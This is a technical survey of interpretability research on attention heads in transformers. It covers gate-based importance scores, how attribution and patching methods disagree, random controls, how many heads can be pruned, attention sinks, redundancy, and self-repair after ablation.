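$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h}).$$

The first term is the model's error on the task's correct answers $y$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that it can't outweigh the first term. Elena Voita and colleagues had already used learned gates to prune heads in 2019. Nam and colleagues' new step is to train the gates twice from the same starting point. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1 and gives the values $G^+$, while a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0 and gives $G^-$.

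If a head helps with the task, its gate stays open even under pressure to close, so $G^-$ measures facilitation. If a head hurts, its gate stays closed even under pressure to open, so $1 - G^+$ measures interference. If a head makes no difference, its gate follows the pressure, and $G^+(1 - G^-)$ measures this irrelevance. For example, $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.05$ give an irrelevance score of about 0.90, and facilitation and interference scores of 0.05 each.

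Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Using a threshold of 0.5, they classified about 63% of heads as irrelevant to questions about syntax and 65% as irrelevant to questions about common sense. For mathematics, they classified only 39% as irrelevant and 53% as helpful. Switching off the heads with high scores changed performance in the predicted direction. Heads that activation patching had identified in one of the models also tended to score high on facilitation.

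The classification is less stable than these averages suggest. Across ten random seeds, 84% of heads helped or hurt in at least one run, but in most of the models, fewer than 5% helped with syntax or common sense in every run. Mathematics was more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads helping in every run. Redundancy would produce this instability. In the two-head case, pressure to close gates can shut either A or B as long as the other stays open, so A may look essential in one run and irrelevant in another.

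In a variant of the method, the gates had to preserve a model's performance when it received written instructions and destroy it when it received only examples, or the reverse. On the task of making singular words plural, one set of gates lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. The model evidently relies on partly different heads in the two cases. Gates meant to preserve performance with instructions worked less well, and accuracy with instructions fell to 21%. The gates show which heads matter to a task, but not what those heads compute.

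### How often the methods disagree

Kadir and colleagues compared a causal and a correlational ranking of single entries in their selected heads' output vectors, which they call "neurons". The causal ranking used the drop in the correct answer's log-probability after zeroing an entry. The correlational ranking used how well the entry's value distinguished retrieval from ordinary questions. The two rankings had the same top entry in only one of five models. In three models, the top entries differed but were in the same head, and in the last they were in different heads.

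Two causal searches also found largely different heads. The first ablated heads individually before testing them further, and the second built up a group by repeatedly adding the head whose removal did the most additional damage. Only 3 to 5 of the 20 heads from the first search were also in the second group, although removing either set did equal damage.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency also gave different results in Qwen3-8B. Replacing the selected head's output with its output for an unrelated question lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.000. Copying the head's output from the retrieval prompt into the unrelated one raised the same log-probability by 1.22, compared with 0.06 for a random head. This resembles the two-head case because the model already gave the right answer a probability close to 1 on the retrieval prompt, but the experiment doesn't show whether other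 heads compensated for the replacement.

Approximations cause further disagreement. Exact patching takes at least one run per component, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect as the gradient of the score multiplied by the change in the component's output. Paul Michel and colleagues used a similar gradient score in 2019 to choose which heads to prune. In the two-head case, a small change to either head leaves the score at its limit, so the gradient is zero and the estimate for each head is 0. Zhang and colleagues describe integrated gradients as a remedy for saturation. This method averages the gradient as the outputs grow from a baseline to their full size. If both heads grow together from zero, the score rises only during the first half of that growth, so each head gets a credit of 0.5 and the credits add up to 1.

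In practice the quality of the shortcut varies from model to model:

- In Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between estimated and exact effects, and 95% overlap between the top 20 heads. The correlation between the complete rankings was only 0.60.
- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared effects layer by layer in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.097 in π0.5, even after the researchers left out one troublesome type of test.

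*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces such failures to curvature. The gradient gives a straight-line estimate of a patch's effect, which is inaccurate when the effect is sharply curved over the size of the patch. Approximate rankings are therefore reasonable for choosing candidates for exact patching, but a low score is weak evidence that a head doesn't matter.

### Why random controls must match in size and depth

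Ablating 100 heads will probably harm a model whichever heads they are, so a drop in performance means little without a control set of other heads to compare against. The control set must contain the same number of heads and should take them from the same layers, because heads at some depths matter more to almost everything. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studied a type of head that is most common in late layers, and drew its controls from those layers so that depth alone couldn't explain the result. Matching layers can be difficult when many heads are ablated. With 512 ablated, some layers had too few other heads left, so the two sets had to overlap.

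Comparing a selected set of heads with one random set is rarely enough, because random sets can score very differently. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) forced sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model to attend to either the right or a wrong part of an image, and measured the difference in the probability of the correct answer. Random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84. A selected set that scored 0.17 could therefore look much better or much worse than random, depending on which random set it was compared with. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$, which can't fall below 0.5 with one random set or 0.048 with 20.

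Some models need more random draws than others. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that matched random sets gave results within about one percentage point of each other in OLMo 1B, while in Pythia 1B the result depended mainly on the random seed.

Huang used half of the copying examples to choose five heads in GPT-2 small and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an effect as the selected five. But ablating the selected heads also hurt arithmetic, and the extra damage to copying compared with arithmetic was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat). Four of the five are in the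 first two layers, so they may affect GPT-2's predictions on many kinds of text.

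## How many attention heads can be removed?

Head pruning permanently removes attention heads from a trained model. Engineers do it to make models smaller and faster, but it also tests claims about what heads do. If a model performs a task equally well without a head, that head evidently wasn't necessary for the task. One 2019 study removed four fifths of the heads in a translation model's encoder with almost no loss in translation quality, while another from the same year could remove only a fifth of the heads in a similar model before its translations got worse. The reasons for this difference also explain much of what researchers have since found in large language models.

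### Three roles in a translation encoder

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models of the 2017 design that translated English into Russian, German or French. The encoder had 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. To find the most important ones, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the logit of the model's top choice and divides it among the neurons of earlier layers, working backwards. If a neuron $v$ is a weighted sum of earlier neurons $u$, each of those receives the share

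$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

of the relevance of $v$. For example, two neurons that add 3 and 1 to $v$ get three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. The relevance of a head is the total for its neurons, relative to the other heads in its layer and averaged over many translation steps. The calculation ignores non-linear activation functions, so it is only approximate.

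In each layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the rest. Voita and colleagues looked at the attention patterns of these heads and identified three roles:

- A positional head gives its largest attention weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was always the token just before or just after.
- A syntactic head gives its largest weight to a word in a particular grammatical relation, and does so at least 10% more often than a rule that always picks the most common distance for that relation. The relations were subject, object, adjective and adverb.
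- A rare-word head attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. Each model had one, in the first layer.

Some later summaries add a "semantic" role or give a percentage of heads for each role, but neither is in the paper.

The evidence for syntactic heads is stronger for some relations and datasets than for others. In the English–Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head for finding an object's verb was right 84% of the time, compared with 46% for the fixed-distance rule. The best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 81% of the time, compared with 80% for the rule. Heads that linked verbs to their subjects were much more accurate in the subtitle model than in one trained on WMT, a standard collection of translation data. Voita and colleagues suspect this is because subtitles contain far more sentences about "I" and "you", so the model must attend more to the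 subject to get the verb right.

The rare-word head was the most relevant head in its layer. In the subtitle model, excluding sentences with only very common tokens, it picked the rarest token in 66% of sentences and one of the two rarest in 83%.

### Pruning with trained gates

A low relevance score doesn't prove that the model can do without a head. Voita and colleagues therefore multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and trained the model to close as many gates as it could. Ideally the training objective would include the number of gates that aren't zero, known as the $L_0$ norm:

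$$L_0(g_1, \ldots, g_h) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \bigl(1 - [g_i = 0]\bigr),$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the gate is exactly zero and 0 otherwise. But this count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient to train on.

Their solution was to make each gate random. During training, they drew its value afresh for every batch of sentences from a distribution between 0 and 1 that has some probability of giving exactly 0 or exactly 1. The parameters $\phi_i$ of this distribution are trainable, and the expected number of open gates changes smoothly with them:

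$$L_C(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\bigr).$$

Three gates with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being closed would count as 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.5 open gates. The full objective is

$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{xent}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda L_C(\phi),$$

where $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the translation error, $\theta$ stands for the model's ordinary weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much each open gate costs. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads.

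Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and continued training the encoder along with the gates. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the functions of pruned encoder heads. By the end, nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed, so they could delete the heads whose gates were closed.

On the WMT data, pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. BLEU scores a translation out of 100 by how much it overlaps with human translations, and the full model scored about 30. On the subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, the encoder needed only 4 of its 48 heads to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

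Pruning removed the specialised heads last. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered all the roles. With further pruning, some roles moved to surviving heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations too. This suggests that translation benefits from the roles, but not that it depends on the particular heads that first had them. The study also did not compare the pruned encoder with one that had lost random heads and received the same extra training.

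In another experiment, Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads, including those in the decoder. The WMT model scored 29.6 with all its heads, 29.62 with 75 and 29.36 with 58. It lost encoder heads first and kept most of its cross-attention heads, which let the decoder attend to the source sentence. The remaining decoder self-attention heads were mostly in lower layers, and the remaining cross-attention heads were mostly in higher ones. Voita and colleagues concluded that the lower decoder layers mainly model the target language and the higher ones mainly use the source sentence.

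They also trained small models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones, and these did worse. The 58-head model scored 28.95, compared with 29.36 for the pruned version, and a 26-head model scored 28.41, compared with 28.90. A model may therefore need more heads to learn a task well than to perform it afterwards.

### Removing heads without retraining

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without changing any of the remaining weights. They gave each of the $N_h$ heads in a layer a mask $\xi_h$, so that the layer's output became

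$$\operatorname{MHAtt}(x, q) = \sum_{h=1}^{N_h} \xi_h \operatorname{Att}_h(x, q),$$

where $\operatorname{Att}_h$ is the output of head $h$ for the query $q$. A mask of 1 keeps the head and a mask of 0 removes it. They used a large English–French translation model with 16 heads per attention layer, and a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Removing heads one at a time made little difference. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads in the translation model changed BLEU significantly, and half of those removals raised it. The largest drop was 0.53, from a score of 36.05. At the threshold Michel and colleagues used, p < 0.01, about one of 96 tests would be significant by chance.

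The next experiment removed all but the best head in a single layer, leaving the other layers intact. In BERT, doing this to any one of the 12 layers caused no significant loss in performance. Most layers of the translation model also needed only one head, but reducing the cross-attention in the last decoder layer to its best head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third of the total.

To prune heads across the whole model, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how sensitive the error $\mathcal{L}$ is to their masks:

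$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

A head may help on some texts and hurt on others, and the absolute value keeps these effects from cancelling out. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest scores. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT without a noticeable loss in performance, but removing more made it fall sharply. Ranking heads this way also worked better than ranking them by the damage from removing each one alone.

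The distinction between important and unimportant heads developed during training. In a smaller German–English model, Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning after each pass through the training data. After each of the first two passes, performance fell steadily as they removed more heads, which suggests that most heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the BLEU score.

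### Why the 2019 figures differ

| Study and model | Attention pruned | Retrained | Heads removed | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues, WMT | Encoder only | Yes | 38 of 48 (79%) | −0.15 BLEU |
| Voita and colleagues, subtitles | Encoder only | Yes | 44 of 48 (92%) | −0.25 BLEU |
| Voita and colleagues, WMT | All types | Yes | 69 of 144 (48%) | +0.02 BLEU |
| Michel and colleagues, translation | All types | No | About 20% | Not noticeable |
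| Michel and colleagues, BERT | Self-attention (the only type) | No | About 40% | Not noticeable |

Retraining probably explains much of the gap. It lets the remaining heads and MLP layers adjust to the removal of the other heads, and the changing roles in the pruned encoder show that they did. When both studies pruned all types of attention in a translation model, the one that retrained could remove 48% of heads and the other about 20%. The models differed in size and language, though, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

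The number of heads that can be removed also depends on the type of attention. The figure of 38 heads out of 48 covers only the encoder, whose heads are the easiest to remove. Michel and colleagues pruned each type separately and found that removing more than 60% of the cross-attention heads ruined the translations. But the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention.

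The figure of 8 heads out of 96 measures something different, because Michel and colleagues removed each head alone, with the other 95 in place. The other 88 heads are not necessarily useless, since heads that are redundant with one another would all have looked useless in this test. This is why a large majority of heads can be harmless to remove alone, while removing much more than a fifth of them together causes serious damage.

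If heads overlap, it makes sense to consider them together when choosing which to keep. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, cluster heads by how their attention patterns differ between classes of text. They keep the head with the highest gradient score in each cluster, then retrain the model. On two text classification tasks, this method did better than competing ones, especially when few heads remained. Gradient scores alone tended to favour heads near the output, while clustering also kept heads in the middle layers. But heads with similar attention patterns can still move different information, so the clusters may not match the heads' real overlap.

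### A model with a known number of features

Nobody knows how many heads a real language model ought to need. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied an artificial task in which the requirement is easier to work out. Each input is a sequence of $L$ random vectors, one of which also contains a signal. The signal is a weighted sum of $F$ hidden directions, or features, and the weights change from one sequence to the next. The model must output the vector with the signal. It has $H$ heads, whose results it averages:

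$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \operatorname{softmax}_{\ell}(k_h \cdot X_\ell)\, X_\ell.$$

Here $X_\ell$ is the vector at position $\ell$. The only learned part of head $h$ is $k_h$, which determines where the head attends. The OV circuit is fixed and copies the input.

During training, the heads first move together towards the average signal, if it isn't zero. They then separate and learn the remaining directions one after another, from strongest to weakest. This fits what Michel and colleagues saw in their German–English model, where the heads differed little in importance at first and more later.

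Sagitova and colleagues then pruned the trained heads one by one and rescaled the output to make up for the missing ones. The number of heads they could remove without a significant loss was close to $H - F$. With 8 heads and 4 features, for example, they could remove about 4 heads.

This relationship comes from simulations and is not a theorem. The remaining heads don't necessarily detect one feature each, because heads with the ordinary softmax often learned mixtures of several. Two other versions of attention, which can switch off a head when it has nothing to contribute, made fewer errors but got worse faster once more than $H - F$ heads were pruned, which suggests that their heads were more specialised.

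The model has a single attention layer, with no residual stream, output matrices or MLP layers, and the researchers chose $F$. For a real model, $F$ is unknown, so the formula can't predict how many heads can be removed. But if a similar relationship holds in real models, a narrow task that involves few features should allow more heads to be removed than a broad one.

### Pruning large language models

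In grouped-query attention, several query heads share the same keys and values, so researchers have to decide what counts as one head. In Llama-3-8B, each group has four query heads. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes the shared keys and values along with all the query heads that use them. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) removes query heads one at a time and deletes the keys and values only when the whole group is gone.

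Large language models can lose a much smaller share of their heads without retraining than the older results might suggest. In *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, Liu and Liu (2025) removed a quarter or a seventh of the heads from four models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The standard methods in their comparison use weights, activations or gradients to choose which heads to remove. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

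| Model | Heads removed | Full model | Standard methods | High layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1/4 | 49.7 | 0.8 to 2.6 | 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1/4 | 36.5 | 0.8 to 7.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1/7 | 78.3 | 18.4 to 53.4 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1/7 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

The last column shows Liu and Liu's own method, which deletes the query and key weights in only the highest layers and keeps the value and output weights. This is milder than removing whole heads, because each position in those layers still uses its own value, though not a mixture from the whole text. Liu and Liu then rescale the result. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds candidates for pruning in the higher layers, by looking for heads that attend mainly to the first token.

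Removing heads harms mathematics more than recall of facts. The same standard methods that left Llama-3.1-8B almost unable to solve GSM8K problems lowered its score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, from 70.6 to between 45.1 and 57.1. Testing only on the quiz would make many more heads look dispensable. Solving a mathematics problem takes a chain of correct steps, so small errors may add up in a way they don't in a one-word answer.

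Dewage and colleagues measured perplexity instead, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. They tested five ways of choosing which heads to remove. The best one for Llama-3-8B used gradients and gave a perplexity of 11.1 after removing 12.5% of heads, 17.7 after 25% and 47.9 after 50%. Their own method keeps heads with unusually large weights, so it needs no text. It gave perplexities of 20.4, 41.4 and 7,227 at the same three levels.

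Dewage and colleagues found that gradient-based pruning of Mistral-7B gave a perplexity of 93.6 with 12.5% of heads removed but only 13.3 with 25% removed. The larger set should include the smaller one, so removing more heads apparently repaired most of the damage. Either the effect of losing a head depends strongly on which others remain, or something went wrong in one of the runs. They used a single random seed, so it is hard to tell which.

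Choosing heads together can make an enormous difference. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, trained a gate for every head while keeping the model's own weights frozen. With their settings, the training minimises

$$\max(0,\ E_{\text{pruned}} - E_{\text{full}}) + \lambda \sum_{i} s_i,$$

where $E_{\text{full}}$ is the complete model's prediction error and $E_{\text{pruned}}$ is its error with some gates closed. The first term penalises any increase in error but gives no reward for a decrease. Each head has a trainable score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and its gate is open when the score is above 0.5.

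| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity before | With trained gates | With random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

Heavy pruning therefore doesn't require retraining. Some of the difference between the two 2019 studies' results may have come from how they chose which heads to remove, since Voita and colleagues trained all the gates together while Michel and colleagues scored each head separately.

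Some of these heads may still be useful for other kinds of text, though. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia articles. When they instead used a benchmark in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, the gates removed a different set of heads from GPT-2 XL, 558 rather than 729.

The Wikipedia-based pruning also removed most of GPT-2 XL's ability to recite its training data, which perplexity didn't measure. Before pruning, the model could continue 5,540 training passages word for word for 32 tokens. Afterwards it could do this for only 473. Random pruning reduced the number to 330, but it also ruined the model in general. Recitation therefore seems to depend on having many heads rather than on a special group of them.

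The rule for choosing heads also matters when researchers simplify heads instead of removing them. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaces the attention weights of 10% to 30% of the heads in Qwen3-4B with fixed patterns averaged over many texts. It compares two rules for choosing heads, one based on how much a head's attention varies and the other on how closely the fixed pattern matches that attention. The first rule gave higher accuracy in all 15 comparisons, even though the fixed patterns matched its chosen heads less closely, so a score that describes individual heads well can still select a bad group to replace. On a sentiment task, accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points with the first rule, but by about 25.6 points with the second when 20% of heads were replaced.

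A few heads cannot be removed without a large loss of accuracy. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed heads one at a time from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, near the output. Most removals had little or no effect on GSM8K, but some lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points. Removing any single encoder head from the 2019 translation model had a far smaller effect. Such a large drop in accuracy could mean that the head is essential to mathematics, or that the model can no longer write a coherent answer without it.

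Testing unrelated tasks helps distinguish these possibilities. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. It found sets of five heads whose removal cut performance on one kind of task by up to 60% but had little effect on unrelated tasks. It also found "universal" heads, whose removal reduced performance on many tasks.

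Removing some heads can even improve performance. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) scored heads by their estimated contribution to two prediction tasks, then removed those with the most extreme scores. As more heads were removed, the number of correct answers first rose, by up to 271 in a 15-billion-parameter model, but then performance collapsed. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it collapsed after the removal of the 200 highest-scoring heads for one task and the 400 highest-scoring for the other.

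Finding the heads that matter most to a task doesn't make it safe to delete the rest. In the compressed-sensing study, models performed poorly on a task when most heads were removed and only the most important ones for that task were kept.

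## Why does removing a head so often change little?

When Michel and colleagues removed encoder heads one at a time from their large translation model, 88 of the 96 removals made no significant difference. A result like this has three possible explanations. The removed head may have been idle on the test texts, another component may have been doing the same job all along, or later components may have compensated for the removal.

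These explanations predict different things. If the head is idle, it writes almost nothing to the residual stream. If two heads do the same job, removing both does more damage than removing each one separately would suggest. If later components compensate for the missing head, their contributions to the logits change after the ablation.

### Idle heads and attention sinks

Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. BERT's heads attend to the separator token in this case. Suppose a head attends to earlier mentions of a name, and none of the 1,000 tokens available to it is one. If they all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head writes an average of 1,000 irrelevant values. But if the first token always scores 12 and the rest score 0, the first token gets 99.4% of the attention. If its value vector is close to zero, the head then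 writes almost nothing, so removing the head would change little. A real match with a score of 20 would still outweigh the first token, so the head would work normally when there is one.

In decoders, the attention sink is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to. This token is often a special marker with no meaning, but an ordinary word in first place can also become a sink.

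*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that sinks and their short value vectors form at the same time during training, and presents this as evidence that each reinforces the other. It also describes a head in Llama 2 7B (layer 16, head 26) that is idle only on some kinds of text. The head attends mainly to a sink on Wikipedia articles but not on code from GitHub.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured how common idle heads are in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They scored each head in 12 ways, using its attention weights, value vectors or output. They ran the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and zeroed the heads that looked idle on each question. They could zero 4.6% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original when they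 scored heads by attention to the first token. They could zero 12.2% when they used the best of the other scores for each model.

The most reliable sign of an idle head was an output vector that was short compared with those of other heads in its layer. Attention to the first token was an unreliable sign, especially in OLMo 2. In one version of that model, it identified only 2.1% of heads as safe to zero, while the best measure identified 20.6%. The heads it selected also depended heavily on the test. In another version, they were concentrated in late layers on MMLU and in early layers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The heads selected by output length were distributed similarly across layers on both tests.

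The set of zeroed heads changed from question to question, so these results don't mean that engineers could permanently delete 12% of the heads. The results also suggest that idleness is only part of the explanation, because Nam and colleagues classified more than 60% of heads as irrelevant to questions about syntax, and idle heads alone probably don't account for so many.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* tested whether heads that attend mostly to the first token, called the sink token, are dispensable. Removing any one of these heads from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 4B barely affected MMLU accuracy. Removing other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. These effects were clearest in Gemma, which has 272 heads, while the other two models have more than 1,000 each. Removing the sink token itself can seriously damage a model that was trained with it.

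Diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly filling in masked text, may depend less on sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the sinks in these models move or vanish from one step to the next, and that masking the main ones does little harm.

### Giving heads another way to be idle

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) links sinks to softmax through tasks in which the right behaviour depends on whether a trigger is present. If softmax causes sinks, a head shouldn't need one when it has another way to write nothing. One such way is to add a constant to the softmax denominator, which lets the attention weights add up to less than 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned term of this kind in each head.

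*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different remedy, multiplying a head's output by a gate that depends on the input. A gate near 0 brings the output near 0 no matter where the head attends, so the model doesn't need attention sinks.

Adding a gate or a constant in the softmax denominator doesn't necessarily give idle heads more to do. A head with a closed gate is as idle as one that attends to a sink, but its attention pattern no longer shows this. "Garbage Attention in Large Language Models" notes that its score would stop working in a model with such a constant, and that nobody has tested whether the redundancy would disappear too.

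### Heads that share a job

In the earlier example of two heads that each bring a score to its limit, removing either one changes nothing. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) looked for a similar effect among induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. It selected the five strongest induction heads in each of several models and ablated them, alone and together with a larger group of heads they belong to.

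In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, removing the five heads alone had very little effect, so other components must have been able to do the same job. In four other models, removing the five heads alone did matter. The separate effects of removing the five and removing the rest of the group added up to much more than the effect of removing the whole group. This happens when each part works only with the other, as in an AND gate. The same kind of head can therefore have substitutes in one model and be hard to replace in another.

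Several heads can also share a job without any of them being redundant. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took Pythia models saved just before and just after they learned a task, and copied attention patterns from the later version into the earlier one. Copying patterns from more heads raised the probability of the right answer further, so no single head was responsible for the whole ability. On a task that involved repeating a sequence, the model needed both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies, since neither could replace the other.

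### The hydra effect

Some components change their contribution when another is ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

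"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance: its direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer, and how far that logit fell when the layer was ablated. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace a severed one. Several late MLP layers also helped the answer's logit recover, because they lowered it less than before the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

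An earlier study of GPT-2 small found backup heads that contribute more after an ablation, and suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training might sometimes break components by accident and so reward robustness, but they didn't test this.

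### Self-repair after removing single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation on ordinary text and after ablating single heads. In Pythia-1B, for example, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and repeated this over a million tokens of The Pile, the collection on which the model was trained. They defined self-repair as

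$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. A head's average self-repair is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen on a particular text.

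Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although in Pythia no head or MLP layer comes after them. The cause is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets scaled up. With no other response, the change in the logit is

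$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

If the logit was 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, measured on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. They called this figure a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. Zero ablation can change the length of the residual stream especially strongly, so they recommended avoiding it or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

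A few MLP neurons also did much of the repair. In over 40% of cases in Llama 7B, the top contributing neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. Many such neurons lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

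### Does the model really repair itself?

In that example, the neuron doesn't take over the head's job. It only stops opposing a signal that is no longer there. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair generally is. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal for this judgement, and varied the signal's strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the opposite verdict). For a later unit $r$, such as a neuron, the contribution to the verdict was approximately

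$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

For example, if $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is removed. Someone who compared only these two points in an ablation experiment might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the unit's contribution is the same linear function of the signal in both cases.

Of 81 later units, 68 responded to the signal in this way, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between, which is good evidence that the response is gradual, at least on this task. But Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion that opposed the signal may differ elsewhere.

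They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than you might expect from Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter and reversing a neuron's signal doesn't necessarily do so.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the sources of compensation separately. They used sentences in which the model must complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and ablated heads that help it find that name. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten most important of these heads led to 0.97 logits of compensation. Copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, accounted for 0.32 logits, other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalisation for most of the rest.

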